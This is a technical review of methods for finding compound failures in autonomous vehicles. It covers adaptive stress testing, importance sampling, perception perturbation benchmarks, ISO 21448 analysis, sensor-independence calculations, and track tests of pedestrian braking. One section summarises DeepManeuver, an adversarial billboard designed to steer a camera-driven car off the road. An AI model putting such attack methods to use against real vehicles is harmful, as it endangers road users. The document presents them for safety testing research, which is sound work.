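In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. At every step, the agent shifted the position at which the truck perceived that vehicle by a new amount. The truck reacted to what it perceived, so the test was closed-loop, although it used position errors instead of images.

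In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, caused collisions in 3.1% of its runs, nine in total. In four of these, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision once the danger was clear. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

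The diffusion model produced collisions less often than adaptive stress testing, but its collisions may be more useful because they are more likely to occur. Their average log-probability was −1,491, about the same as for ordinary random runs, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. A difference of 10 in log-probability means a factor of about 22,000 in probability. The adaptive stress testing agent had found errors that would almost certainly cause a crash but are extremely unlikely to happen.

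The penalty α explains part of this. In a trial of settings, raising α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with collisions from 45% to 96% and lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. The agent also tended to repeat one pattern of error, a known weakness of the method. Across its failures, errors just before the collision mattered most, and errors in distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors.

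### From one failure to a failure rate

A failing sequence found by search proves that the tested software can fail in that way, but neither the sequence nor its probability gives the overall failure rate. In the three-step example, the most likely failing sequence has a probability of 2.6%, but the system fails 14.2% of the time because 23 of the 27 possible sequences lead to failure.

The same distinction applies to the truck results. The 94.6% figure comes from an agent that was trying to cause crashes. The 2,000 random runs are better evidence of how often crashes happen, but even they are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that random testing for a failure with a probability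 of one in a billion could take billions of runs.

Their alternative is to choose harmful disturbances more often than they would really occur and then correct for having done so. Each failing run receives a weight, which is the product over all steps of

true probability of the disturbance / probability with which the search chose it.

The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose that in the three-step example the search chooses no disturbance 40% of the time, a mild one 50% and a severe one 10%. It produces "mild, mild, none" in 10% of runs instead of 2.6%, so each such failure counts as 0.26 of a failure. The estimate is reliable only if the search can reach every kind of failure. A method that settles on one pattern will usually underestimate the probability.

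*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses splitting to estimate how often a lane-changing car breaks a traffic rule because of noisy perception. Splitting methods work in stages, keeping the runs that come closest to failure and restarting copies from them. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get through each stage. If half get through each of ten stages, the estimate is about one in a thousand.

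Both kinds of estimate depend on the disturbance model. Warner and colleagues used an assumed distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring real ones. They meant it as an upper limit, with a typical distance error of 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one, but this does not follow if real errors persist. Glare or a partly hidden vehicle can push the perceived position the same way for a second or more, while a model that draws a fresh error at every step gives such a run an extremely low probability. In the three-step example, if a second mild disturbance followed the first 60% of the time instead of 18%, the harmful pair would be more than three times as likely.

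Delecki and colleagues' rain model has the opposite problem, since it lets the rate jump from 20 to 40 millimetres an hour in a single step. A sequence that relies on such jumps shows a weakness in the software but may never occur on a road. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* proposes learning the distribution of sensor noise from data, which would make the probabilities more meaningful.

### When an error changes the next image

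The lidar scenes were recordings, so the software's output did not affect the next scan. This is called open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the car may correct a steering error, or the error may carry it into a view that it handles even worse.

von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, used this feedback to design a harmful pattern for a roadside billboard. The simulated car steers with a version of DAVE-2, a fairly simple network that turns each camera image directly into a steering angle. One wrong angle rarely matters, because the car limits how fast the wheels can turn and a new image arrives within a fraction of a second. An earlier method, DeepBillboard, therefore fits one pattern to many images from a normal drive. But once that pattern begins to work, the car leaves the normal route and the images no longer match.

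DeepManeuver instead updates the pattern as the simulated car moves. At each step n it minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

- the gap between the network's steering for the current image and the steering the attacker wants,
- the gaps between the network's steering for each earlier image and the steering the car actually took there.

The second part is necessary because the final billboard cannot change during a drive. Its pattern must still produce the early swerves that brought the car to its later positions.

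The researchers then tested each pattern, without further changes, in ten new runs. DeepManeuver forced the car off the road 20.7 percentage points more often than DeepBillboard, averaged over six combinations of road and direction at three pattern resolutions. Pushing the car left on a straight road worked in 21% to 30% of runs with DeepManeuver, compared with less than 1% with DeepBillboard. Pushing it right worked almost every time with either method, probably because the network had seen more right turns in training.

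The average steering error was a poor guide to the car's path. On a scale where 1 is full lock, the car left a right-hand bend in 54.6% of runs with an average error of 0.060 to the left, but left a left-hand bend in only 9.2% of runs with an average error of 0.054. On the straight road, the most successful set of patterns for pushing the car left had an average error slightly to the right, because the car drifted right in many of the unsuccessful runs.

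DeepManeuver uses one billboard with a fixed appearance rather than a combination of perturbations, and only the car's view of the billboard changes. Small errors add up over time because an attacker designed them to, so the success rates do not carry over to ordinary glare or shadow.

### Perturbations that move between frames

The PerturbationDrive software library applies more ordinary perturbations to a simulated car's camera images as the car drives. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, used it with DAVE-2 in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They applied one perturbation per run and held its level constant, testing five levels on ten roads. Separately, they measured how the same perturbations affected a network that labels every pixel of a road scene.

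| Perturbation | Pixel-labelling score (0.66 when clean) | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Snow hardly affected the labelling but made the car leave the road in 35 of 50 Udacity runs, while random pixels harmed the labelling much more than the driving. The labelling and the steering came from different networks processing different images, which weakens the evidence for a gap between perception and driving. The difference between the simulators is more informative. Snow was among the most harmful perturbations in one and nearly harmless in the other, so a result from a single simulator may not hold elsewhere.

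*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) added video overlays of rain, snow, smoke or glare that continue smoothly from frame to frame, and simulated drops that settle on the lens and slide across the view. A drop that stays over a pedestrian for a second can make the detector miss her in so many consecutive frames that the tracker deletes her track.

The library can also search for harmful tests with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the most damaging tests and varies them. Each test consists of a road, one type of perturbation and one intensity, so the search cannot find a failure that occurs only when glare is followed by a wet lens. Adding a second perturbation and a starting time for each would allow it to find such failures, but would make the search space much larger.

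### Seventy-two perturbations on a real street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied the same approach to a full-size Volkswagen Passat. Software altered the live camera or lidar data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with bends and parked cars. The camera system was again a DAVE-2-type network, and the lidar system had separate modules for perception, planning and control. The study covers 72 perturbations, though some took too long to compute to be used on the road. Each run used one perturbation at a fixed level. The researchers began at the highest level and tried lower ones only after a failure.

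They also applied the perturbations to recorded data from the same street, so the recorded and road results can be compared directly for the same software. Camera settings that caused larger steering errors on the recording tended to cause more failures on the road, with a rank correlation of 0.56. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. None of the five camera settings with the largest recorded error was among the five with the highest failure rate, but this means little because there was about one run per setting, so many settings must have tied at a failure rate of 100%.

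The mismatch is clearer in individual cases. Thinning out the lidar points left 74% of the usual detections on the recording, yet the car completed its route at the highest level. Scattered noise left 96%, but the car failed at all three levels. In the lidar runs, nearby vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the system's output. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

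Failures also depended on the car's location, clustering at a few places such as the bends and the parked cars. At the three highest levels of simulated glare, the car drove about half the route and then turned too little in a bend. A constant perturbation can therefore be harmless on one stretch of road and cause a failure on the next.

The researchers also retrained the camera network on images with one artificial perturbation each, then tested it in real bad conditions. With low sun, raindrops, mud on the windscreen or a wet road, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed only one. The researchers used the same street for training and testing, and they tested the four conditions separately, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last with mud on the windscreen and the sun ahead at the same time.

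### A driving model that explains itself

Some newer models produce a written explanation along with a planned path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of them, NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving clips. The perturbations were four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkening, and brightening, each applied separately. The test was open-loop, meaning that the model planned 6.4 seconds of driving from the altered images but its plans were not carried out.

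The planned path differed from the real one by 2.00 metres on average with clean images and by 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise. The model's explanations changed in 52.7% of clips. In one example, the explanation no longer mentioned the vehicle directly ahead and described nothing as needing attention, with the same expressed confidence as before. Darkening the images changed 39.0% of the explanations but added only 0.05 metres to the average path error, too little to distinguish from chance.

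Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the path moved by 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points of the path, not a distance on the road. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical shift per point of about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. Their 5-metre threshold for an unsafe change corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. They describe a 5-metre change as enough to cross several lanes, which would be true only if nearly all of the shift fell on a few points.

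Given the fivefold difference, a changed explanation could still serve as a warning sign. Under the mildest noise, it caught 78.7% of the changes above the threshold, with false alarms in 4.1% of the other clips. The warning was least reliable under the heaviest noise, where it caught 63.3% with 27.1% false alarms. It also requires a clean copy of each altered image, which a car on the road does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next instead. That might catch a sudden burst of glare but could miss fog that thickens slowly, because the explanation might never change abruptly. Their test alters each clip only once, so it cannot show how the model would respond to thickening fog.

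## Safety analysis of combined conditions and shared causes

Searching for harmful sequences requires a simulator and a system to run in it. Safety engineers start earlier, by working out from the design which combinations of conditions could cause harm and how often they would occur. A mistake at this stage can carry through to later tests. For example, if the analysis treats a camera and a lidar as independent backups, engineers may not test the conditions that weaken both.

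### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The car industry has separate safety standards for broken parts and for parts that work as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed circuit or a software bug. A camera whose image is washed out by direct sun has no such fault, so it falls under ISO 21448, published in June 2022.

ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The condition does this by activating a "functional insufficiency", a weakness in the system's specification or performance. If low sun makes a camera miss a pedestrian, the low sun is the triggering condition and the camera's limited brightness range is the insufficiency. A note to the definition allows for "multiple conditions that can gradually happen", so the definition covers sequential perturbations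 as well as overlapping ones.

The standard also classifies insufficiencies by how many components they involve. A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour, while a multiple-point insufficiency does so only when combined with insufficiencies in other components. Either kind may be activated by one triggering condition or by several, which gives four cases.

| | One condition | Two conditions |
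|---|---|---|
| Single-point | Low sun blinds the only camera | The only camera copes with sun and with shadow, but not with both |
| Multiple-point | Fog weakens the camera and the lidar | Low sun blinds the camera while mud covers the lidar |

Compound failures belong in the right-hand column. Fog that weakens both sensors is a common cause because that single condition is enough to make several components fail together.

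ISO's example of a combination is a motorway assistant that requires an attentive driver. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm can occur only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) lists methods from the SOTIF standard for finding such cases, including analysis of common triggering conditions, dependencies between functions, and redundancies in the design. The paper applies the standard to a module that plans a car's path, assuming that the module receives a complete list of nearby road users and accurate information about the road surface. This is a reasonable way to study one module, but it doesn't cover a missed pedestrian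 on a road whose grip is overestimated, and finding that combination requires analysing the modules together.

Wan (2025) states in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts these conditions into five groups, including weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users, and describes the dependencies between conditions as a further challenge.

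### Low sun and a wet road in a fault tree

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them are needed. Suppose a car fails to stop for a pedestrian only if it detects her late and also needs a long distance to stop. Late detection requires low sun reflecting off a wet road, and the long stopping distance requires a wet road. The tree is then

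failure to stop = (low sun AND wet road) AND wet road.

The wet road appears twice but is one event, so the expression reduces to "low sun AND wet road". If the sun is low 10% of the time, the road is wet 20% of the time and the two are independent, the combination occurs 2% of the time. An engineer who overlooks the repetition and multiplies all three entries gets 0.4%, a fifth of the correct value. The repetition is much harder to spot in a tree with hundreds of entries built by several teams.

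*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which derives fault trees for automated driving, notes that the tree becomes a more general graph when several components share an input. It also divides hazardous braking into three cases, where braking is interrupted for too long, is too weak, or both. In the first two cases, one quantity exceeds its limit while the other stays within its limit. If the limits are too loose, an interruption and a weakening that are each just within their limits could together cause a crash, and that failure would fit none of the three cases.

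Basic fault trees also treat each event as either present or absent, whereas low sun and a wet road usually only change the chance of a miss. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The table for a missed pedestrian might look like this, with invented numbers.

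| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| High sun | 1% missed | 2% missed |
| Low sun | 3% missed | 20% missed |

The bottom-right entry is set independently of the other three, so the network can represent an interaction of any size. However, that entry must come from data or judgement, and the combination may be too rare for either to be reliable.

### Learning the network from lidar recordings

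Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, describe a network of this kind that they first presented in 2021. Two lidar experts drew its arrows, which run from weather to road condition and light, from both of these to reflections, and from reflections to whether the lidar system misses an object. Occlusion and truncation, meaning that part of the object is out of view, also affect misses. The table for reflections would therefore include the combined effect of low sun and a wet road.

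The researchers filled in the tables from about 20,000 instances, recorded mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. They divided the area around the car into 20-by-10-metre cells and gave each cell its own network, because a miss close to the car is more dangerous and fog does more harm at a distance. The resulting maps showed more misses far from the car and among largely occluded objects.

The dataset is small for studying combinations of conditions. It covers an area of 140 cells, with about 143 instances per cell on average. If occlusion has three levels and truncation and reflection have two each, the table for misses in each cell has 12 rows, with about 12 instances per row. The conditional maps in the paper fix only one condition at a time, although the method allows several. Some cells show zero misses next to cells with many, and the experts asked for more data there.

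One of their comparisons is also easy to misread. To find out what causes misses, they calculated what share of missed objects were largely occluded and what share were recorded in daylight. These shares depend on how common a condition is as well as how harmful it is. If 95% of a recording took place in daylight and light made no difference, 95% of the misses would still occur in daylight.

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) later looked for conditions that the experts had left out. They selected scenes to which the network assigned an unusually low probability, about 3.7% of the test scenes on average, and the experts tried to explain them. For missed objects, the experts suggested a new condition in 33 scenes and found none in 29.

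Traffic density was among the most frequent suggestions. Adding it to the network reduced the number of improbable scenes by about 25% for misses and 50% for occlusion. The experts concluded that dense traffic both hides more objects and makes misses more likely, so simply comparing hidden and visible objects would attribute some of the effect of traffic to occlusion. The same mistake is possible with pairs of conditions. If wet roads and low sun coincide mostly in heavy commuter traffic, some of their apparent joint effect may come from the traffic. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that another missing variable could explain the effect of traffic density.

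*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) builds on both studies. In the 2021 work, Adee and colleagues planned to combine the maps for different kinds of sensor to find the conditions that trigger failures in several of them.

### Does a second sensor multiply safety?

If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. This calculation applies the independence baseline to two sensors instead of two perturbations. It fails when one condition affects both sensors, as the following invented example shows.

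| | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Harmful condition | 1% | 5% | 5% | 2,500 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.149% | 0.149% | 26 |

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives 2.2 joint misses per million encounters. The true figure is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,500, or about 26 per million, which is about twelve times as high. The sensors are independent within each row, so only the condition links their misses. About 96% of the joint misses occur in the 1% of encounters where the condition is present.

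The multiplication is attractive because it saves an enormous amount of testing. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety process behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their miss rates as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

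p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Testing the complete car to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors work on different physical principles, but only "in this first analysis". Their full process analyzes dependent performance separately. That step is essential because the 1,000 encounters would almost never reveal a shared weakness. At the rates in the table above, each sensor would miss one or two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, much like the sensors in the BMW example, but the chance of seeing even one joint miss by the camera and lidar would be only 2.6%. If engineers instead collected 1,000 encounters in the harmful condition, they could expect 50 misses from each sensor and two or three joint misses.

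### When a different sensor still helps

A second sensor is valuable even when it shares a weakness with the first. The camera in the table misses 1,490 pedestrians per million by itself, and adding the lidar reduces the misses 57-fold. Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates, as if they failed independently, overstates the reduction as 671-fold. A camera-only car, like those under investigation after crashes, has no lidar or radar to detect pedestrians the camera misses.

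The size of the error depends on how much the condition affects each sensor. When a single condition is either present or absent, the joint miss rate is

(average camera rate × average lidar rate) + f × (1 − f) × (camera's rise) × (lidar's rise),

where f is the share of encounters with the condition and a "rise" is the increase in a sensor's miss rate when the condition is present. In the example, the second term is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.049 × 0.049, or 23.8 per million. If either sensor is unaffected, its rise is zero and the simple multiplication is exactly right. Radar in fog comes close to this case.

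The next table varies the example. Except in the last row, the sensors' misses are independent once the conditions are known.

| What degrades the sensors | Both miss, per million | Product of the averages, per million |
|---|---|---|
| The condition affects only the camera | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each sensor has its own harmful condition, and the two never coincide | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Each has its own, and they coincide half the time | 14 | 2.2 |
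| They share one harmful condition | 26 | 2.2 |
| They share one, and in it they miss the same pedestrians | 501 | 2.2 |

Sensors with different weaknesses therefore help most when the conditions that expose those weaknesses rarely coincide. A camera that struggles in low sun and a lidar that struggles in fog might work well together on a road where fog clears before the sun comes through, but poorly where sun often shines through thin fog. Sensors that rely on different physics can still miss the same object, as in the last row. When a pedestrian is mostly hidden behind a van, both the camera and the lidar can detect only a small part of them, and the second sensor reduces misses only threefold.

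The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. The camera and lidar figures so far are for a car that brakes if either sensor detects the pedestrian. If both must agree, which avoids braking for phantom objects, the car with the shared harmful condition fails to brake in about 2,950 encounters per million, roughly twice as often as with the camera alone. Adding a third sensor with the same rates and using BMW's two-out-of-three rule reduces this to about 75 per million, compared with 6.7 if the misses were independent.

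By the same calculation, halving both sensors' miss rates in ordinary conditions would reduce joint misses only from 26 to 25.2. Halving the rates in the harmful condition would reduce joint misses to 7.2, even though that condition accounts for only 1% of encounters and barely affects an average test score.

### Camera and lidar tested together

Different sensors can fail on the same object, as research on deliberate attacks has shown. In 2021, Cao, Wang and colleagues reported in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that they had designed an object whose shape could let it escape detection by both sensors.

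In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how Baidu's Apollo driving software handled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in a closed-loop simulator. The faults had ordinary causes, including rain, strong light and damage. For each fault, they ran 100 traffic scenarios and kept only those that Apollo completed safely without the fault. They then searched for fault settings that caused collisions, traffic violations, blocked road users or failures to reach the destination.

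| Cause | Camera fault alone | Lidar fault alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Sensor tilted out of position | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Raindrops on the lens; rain, snow or dirt on the lidar | 10.2 | 85.8 |

The figures are average safety violations over ten repetitions. Apollo withstood many camera faults because the lidar compensated for them, but the camera could not compensate for lidar faults. The researchers explain that Apollo uses the lidar's distance measurements directly to recognise and avoid obstacles. Unlike in the worked example, the two sensors are therefore not interchangeable backups.

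Tian, Ding and colleagues combined only faults with a shared cause, because they considered simultaneous unrelated faults in several sensors too rare to test. They found that in most cases one sensor could supply what the other had lost. The exception was strong light, such as a high beam, which overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar's detectors. They concluded that safety violations become significantly more frequent when strong light disrupts both sensors.

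This result is good evidence of a common cause but weak evidence of compound failure. Strong light on the lidar alone caused violations in about two-thirds of the scenarios, so many of the joint failures probably did not need the camera fault. The counts for single faults, 28.1 for the camera and 65.7 for the lidar, add up to 93.8, so even 90 failures in 100 joint scenarios would not prove that any of them required both faults.

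The search also chooses new settings for every fault, so the single and joint tests may differ in severity. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than half as many as the lidar fault alone. This is more likely because the lidar fault in the single test also covers snow, mist and mud than because rain on the camera protects the car.

The researchers then recreated some of the simulated failures with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. When they shone a powerful torch at the camera and lidar, 92% of the selected failures recurred on average, compared with 60% for a partly covered lens. The simulated failures can therefore happen on a real vehicle, but 92% is not the chance of failing in strong light, because every selected case had already failed in simulation. The researchers did not physically test strong light on the camera or lidar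 alone.

Researchers can run those separate tests on perception models with Occluded nuScenes, an altered version of the nuScenes driving recordings. The dataset, described in *Descriptor: Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025), covers four kinds of camera degradation, including dirt, scratches and water blur, and three each for radar and lidar. The camera images come already degraded, while users run scripts to degrade the radar and lidar data at a chosen strength. They can, for example, switch off one of the five radars, delete up to 99% of the lidar points, or remove all points within a chosen angle in front of the car.

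Kumar and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. With degraded sensor data, the score fell from 47.4 to 34.3 for marking the areas occupied by vehicles, from 70.9 to 60.1 for mapping the road, and from 56.6 to 48.6 for detecting objects in three dimensions. They report only one degraded score per model and do not separate the effects of degrading each sensor alone from those of degrading both, so these figures do not show whether fusion fails when both are affected. Researchers could use the dataset to test this by running the same scenes clean, with only the camera degraded, with only the lidar degraded, and with both degraded.

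Testers would need to choose severities carefully, since the lowest dirt setting reduced images' similarity to the originals by 0.43 on a standard measure, about as much as the highest water-blur setting (0.45). The scripts also delete lidar points at random regardless of distance, whereas real fog removes distant returns first. Spray from a lorry ahead would cover the front camera and the front of the lidar together. A test that places dirt and a lidar blind spot at random would often affect different parts of the scene, which could make fusion look safer than it is.

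### How often conditions coincide

A failure rate for a combination of conditions is useful only alongside an estimate of how often the combination occurs. Multiplying the frequencies of the separate conditions usually gives the wrong estimate, because many conditions share a cause. A low sun, for example, can cause several at once. A van 2 metres tall casts a shadow just over 1 metre long on level ground when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and more than 11 metres long when the sun is at 10 degrees. If a car is driving towards the low sun, sunlight shines into its camera, shadows stretch towards the car, and the side of a pedestrian that faces the camera is in shade.

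Suppose the sun is low in 10% of driving, shadows are long in 10% and glare occurs in 5%. Multiplying these gives 0.05%, or one minute in 2,000. A correct calculation uses the frequency of each condition given the ones before it:

P(low sun) × P(long shadows, given low sun) × P(glare, given both).

If shadows are long 90% of the time when the sun is low, and glare occurs in 40% of those cases, the result is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 3.6%. The combination is 72 times as common as the multiplication suggests. (All the percentages are invented, but the direction of the error follows from the geometry.)

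Multiplying separate frequencies can also overestimate how often two conditions coincide. Rain, for example, wets the road, but its clouds hide the sun. In the fault-tree example, the sun was low 10% of the time and the road was wet 20% of the time, which gives 2% for both if they are unrelated. Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and that the sun is low and visible in 12% of dry weather and 2% of rain, while the road is wet in 3% of dry weather and 88% of rain. The separate frequencies are still 10% and 20%, but the two conditions coincide only 0.64% of the time, about a third of the 2% obtained by multiplying. A Bayesian network handles this correctly if it has arrows from weather to both conditions, as in the lidar study. Where roads stay wet for hours after the sky clears, the overestimate could shrink or become an underestimate.

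Werling and colleagues warn that modelling rain and road friction independently could underestimate the risk in the same way. Such a model would pair most heavy rain with good grip, so it would rarely produce cases where the car has both poor perception and a long stopping distance.

The frequency of a combination should also be measured per encounter with a pedestrian, not per hour of driving. If children walk to school when the winter sun is low, a combination that occurs during 3.6% of driving time could account for a much larger share of encounters with children.

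Recordings of ordinary driving give the most direct estimate, but they contain few examples of rare conditions. In the second study by Adee and colleagues, only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads, too few for the experts to decide whether urban driving affected misses. Adding examples of a rare condition helps to measure the detector's performance in it, but as they noted in their earlier work, the data then no longer show how often the condition occurs. Engineers can avoid this by estimating failure rates from tests that deliberately include many difficult combinations, and frequencies from weather records, road maps and unselected driving. For low sun, they can calculate the sun's direction on any street at any time of year, so they mainly need to measure cloud, traffic and the presence of pedestrians.

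## Track tests and crash investigations

Simulation and safety analysis can identify combinations of conditions that might cause a failure, but only evidence from real vehicles can confirm that cars on the road fail in this way. Engineers can choose and repeat the conditions on a test track, while crash investigators have only a single drive and whatever data the car recorded.

### Clothing and street lighting

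Earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, found that automatic braking for pedestrians lowers the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but brings no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether brighter streets or more visible clothing would help. They drove three small 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore white clothing, black clothing alone, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

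The researchers tested every combination of clothing and lighting with low beams. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average reduction in speed before impact. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
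| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams, black clothing and no street lighting, the Honda slowed by 40%, the Mazda by 68% and the Subaru by 100%.

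The effect of clothing depended on lighting for both the Honda and the Mazda. On the unlit road, the reflective jacket improved the Mazda's average from 30% to 53%, but at 20 lux it lowered the average from 84% to 62%. White clothing made no difference to the Honda's average on the unlit road, but at 10 lux it raised the average from 9% to 95%.

The reflective strips alone caused a failure. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing them, even at 20 lux, where both cars slowed for one in plain black clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have perceived the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole person. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the cars that ignored the dummy had both.

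Whether any failure needed both unfavorable clothing and unfavorable lighting depends on the requirement and on which outfit counts as normal. The next table treats black clothing and dimmer lighting as the two perturbations. Its last column shows the result expected if their separate effects added.

| Comparison | Neither | Dimmer only | Black only | Both | Both, if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
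| Mazda: jacket or black, 20 lux or none | 62% | 53% | 84% | 30% | 75% |
| Honda: white or black, 20 or 10 lux | 62% | 95% | 39% | 9% | 72% |

If the cars were required to cut speed by 35%, both would pass with either perturbation alone but fail with the two together. These would be compound failures in production cars, with a strong harmful interaction.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the gaps suggests. The 35% requirement fits the data because it was chosen afterwards. Each car's grid also contains 18 possible comparisons of this kind, so a few could look like compound failures by chance. Each average covers at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. The averages combine crossings from the near and far sides of the road, so 53% could mean that the car stopped for a pedestrian from one side and barely slowed for one from the other. If the requirement is to avoid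 hitting the dummy, the Honda and the Mazda fail in every cell of the grid, which rules out a compound failure.

The Subaru is the only car that could show a compound failure by that stricter requirement. It hit the dummy once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore reflective strips at 10 lux. It avoided the dummy in strips at 20 lux and in black clothing at 10 lux, so the collision technically qualifies. But the car also stopped for the strips with no street lighting, so dim light was probably not the cause.

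The collision may have been more serious than IIHS reports in its news release, which gives a speed reduction of more than 80% for that run. With 52 perfect runs, that would give the Subaru an overall average above 99%, but Kidd and Spivey report 98%. For the average to be that low, the car must have slowed by no more than about 20% in the failed run. The 82% in the grid is therefore probably an average over several runs, most of them successful.

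### Euro NCAP adds one variation at a time

Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, began testing for consistent performance under varied conditions in January 2026. But its standard tests leave out most of the perturbations in this report's examples. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) requires a dry track, visibility of more than a kilometre and no strong shadows across the test area. In direct sunlight, the car must not drive towards or away from the sun.

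The variations come in "robustness layers", which Palao, Schram and colleagues describe in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. In tests of frontal and lane-departure collisions, the layers account for about 10% of the score. Another 10% comes from harder speeds and impact positions, and the remaining 80% comes from the standard range. A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it gets at least half of the available standard score.

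Some layers change how the target moves, for example its speed, heading or starting position, or let a human drive the test car instead of a robot. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and the laboratory picks one layer at random for each scenario and applies it in the tests that check those predictions. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer, and the laboratory runs the remaining tests without that layer. Because the laboratory never applies two of these layers together, it can't find a failure that occurs only when both are present.

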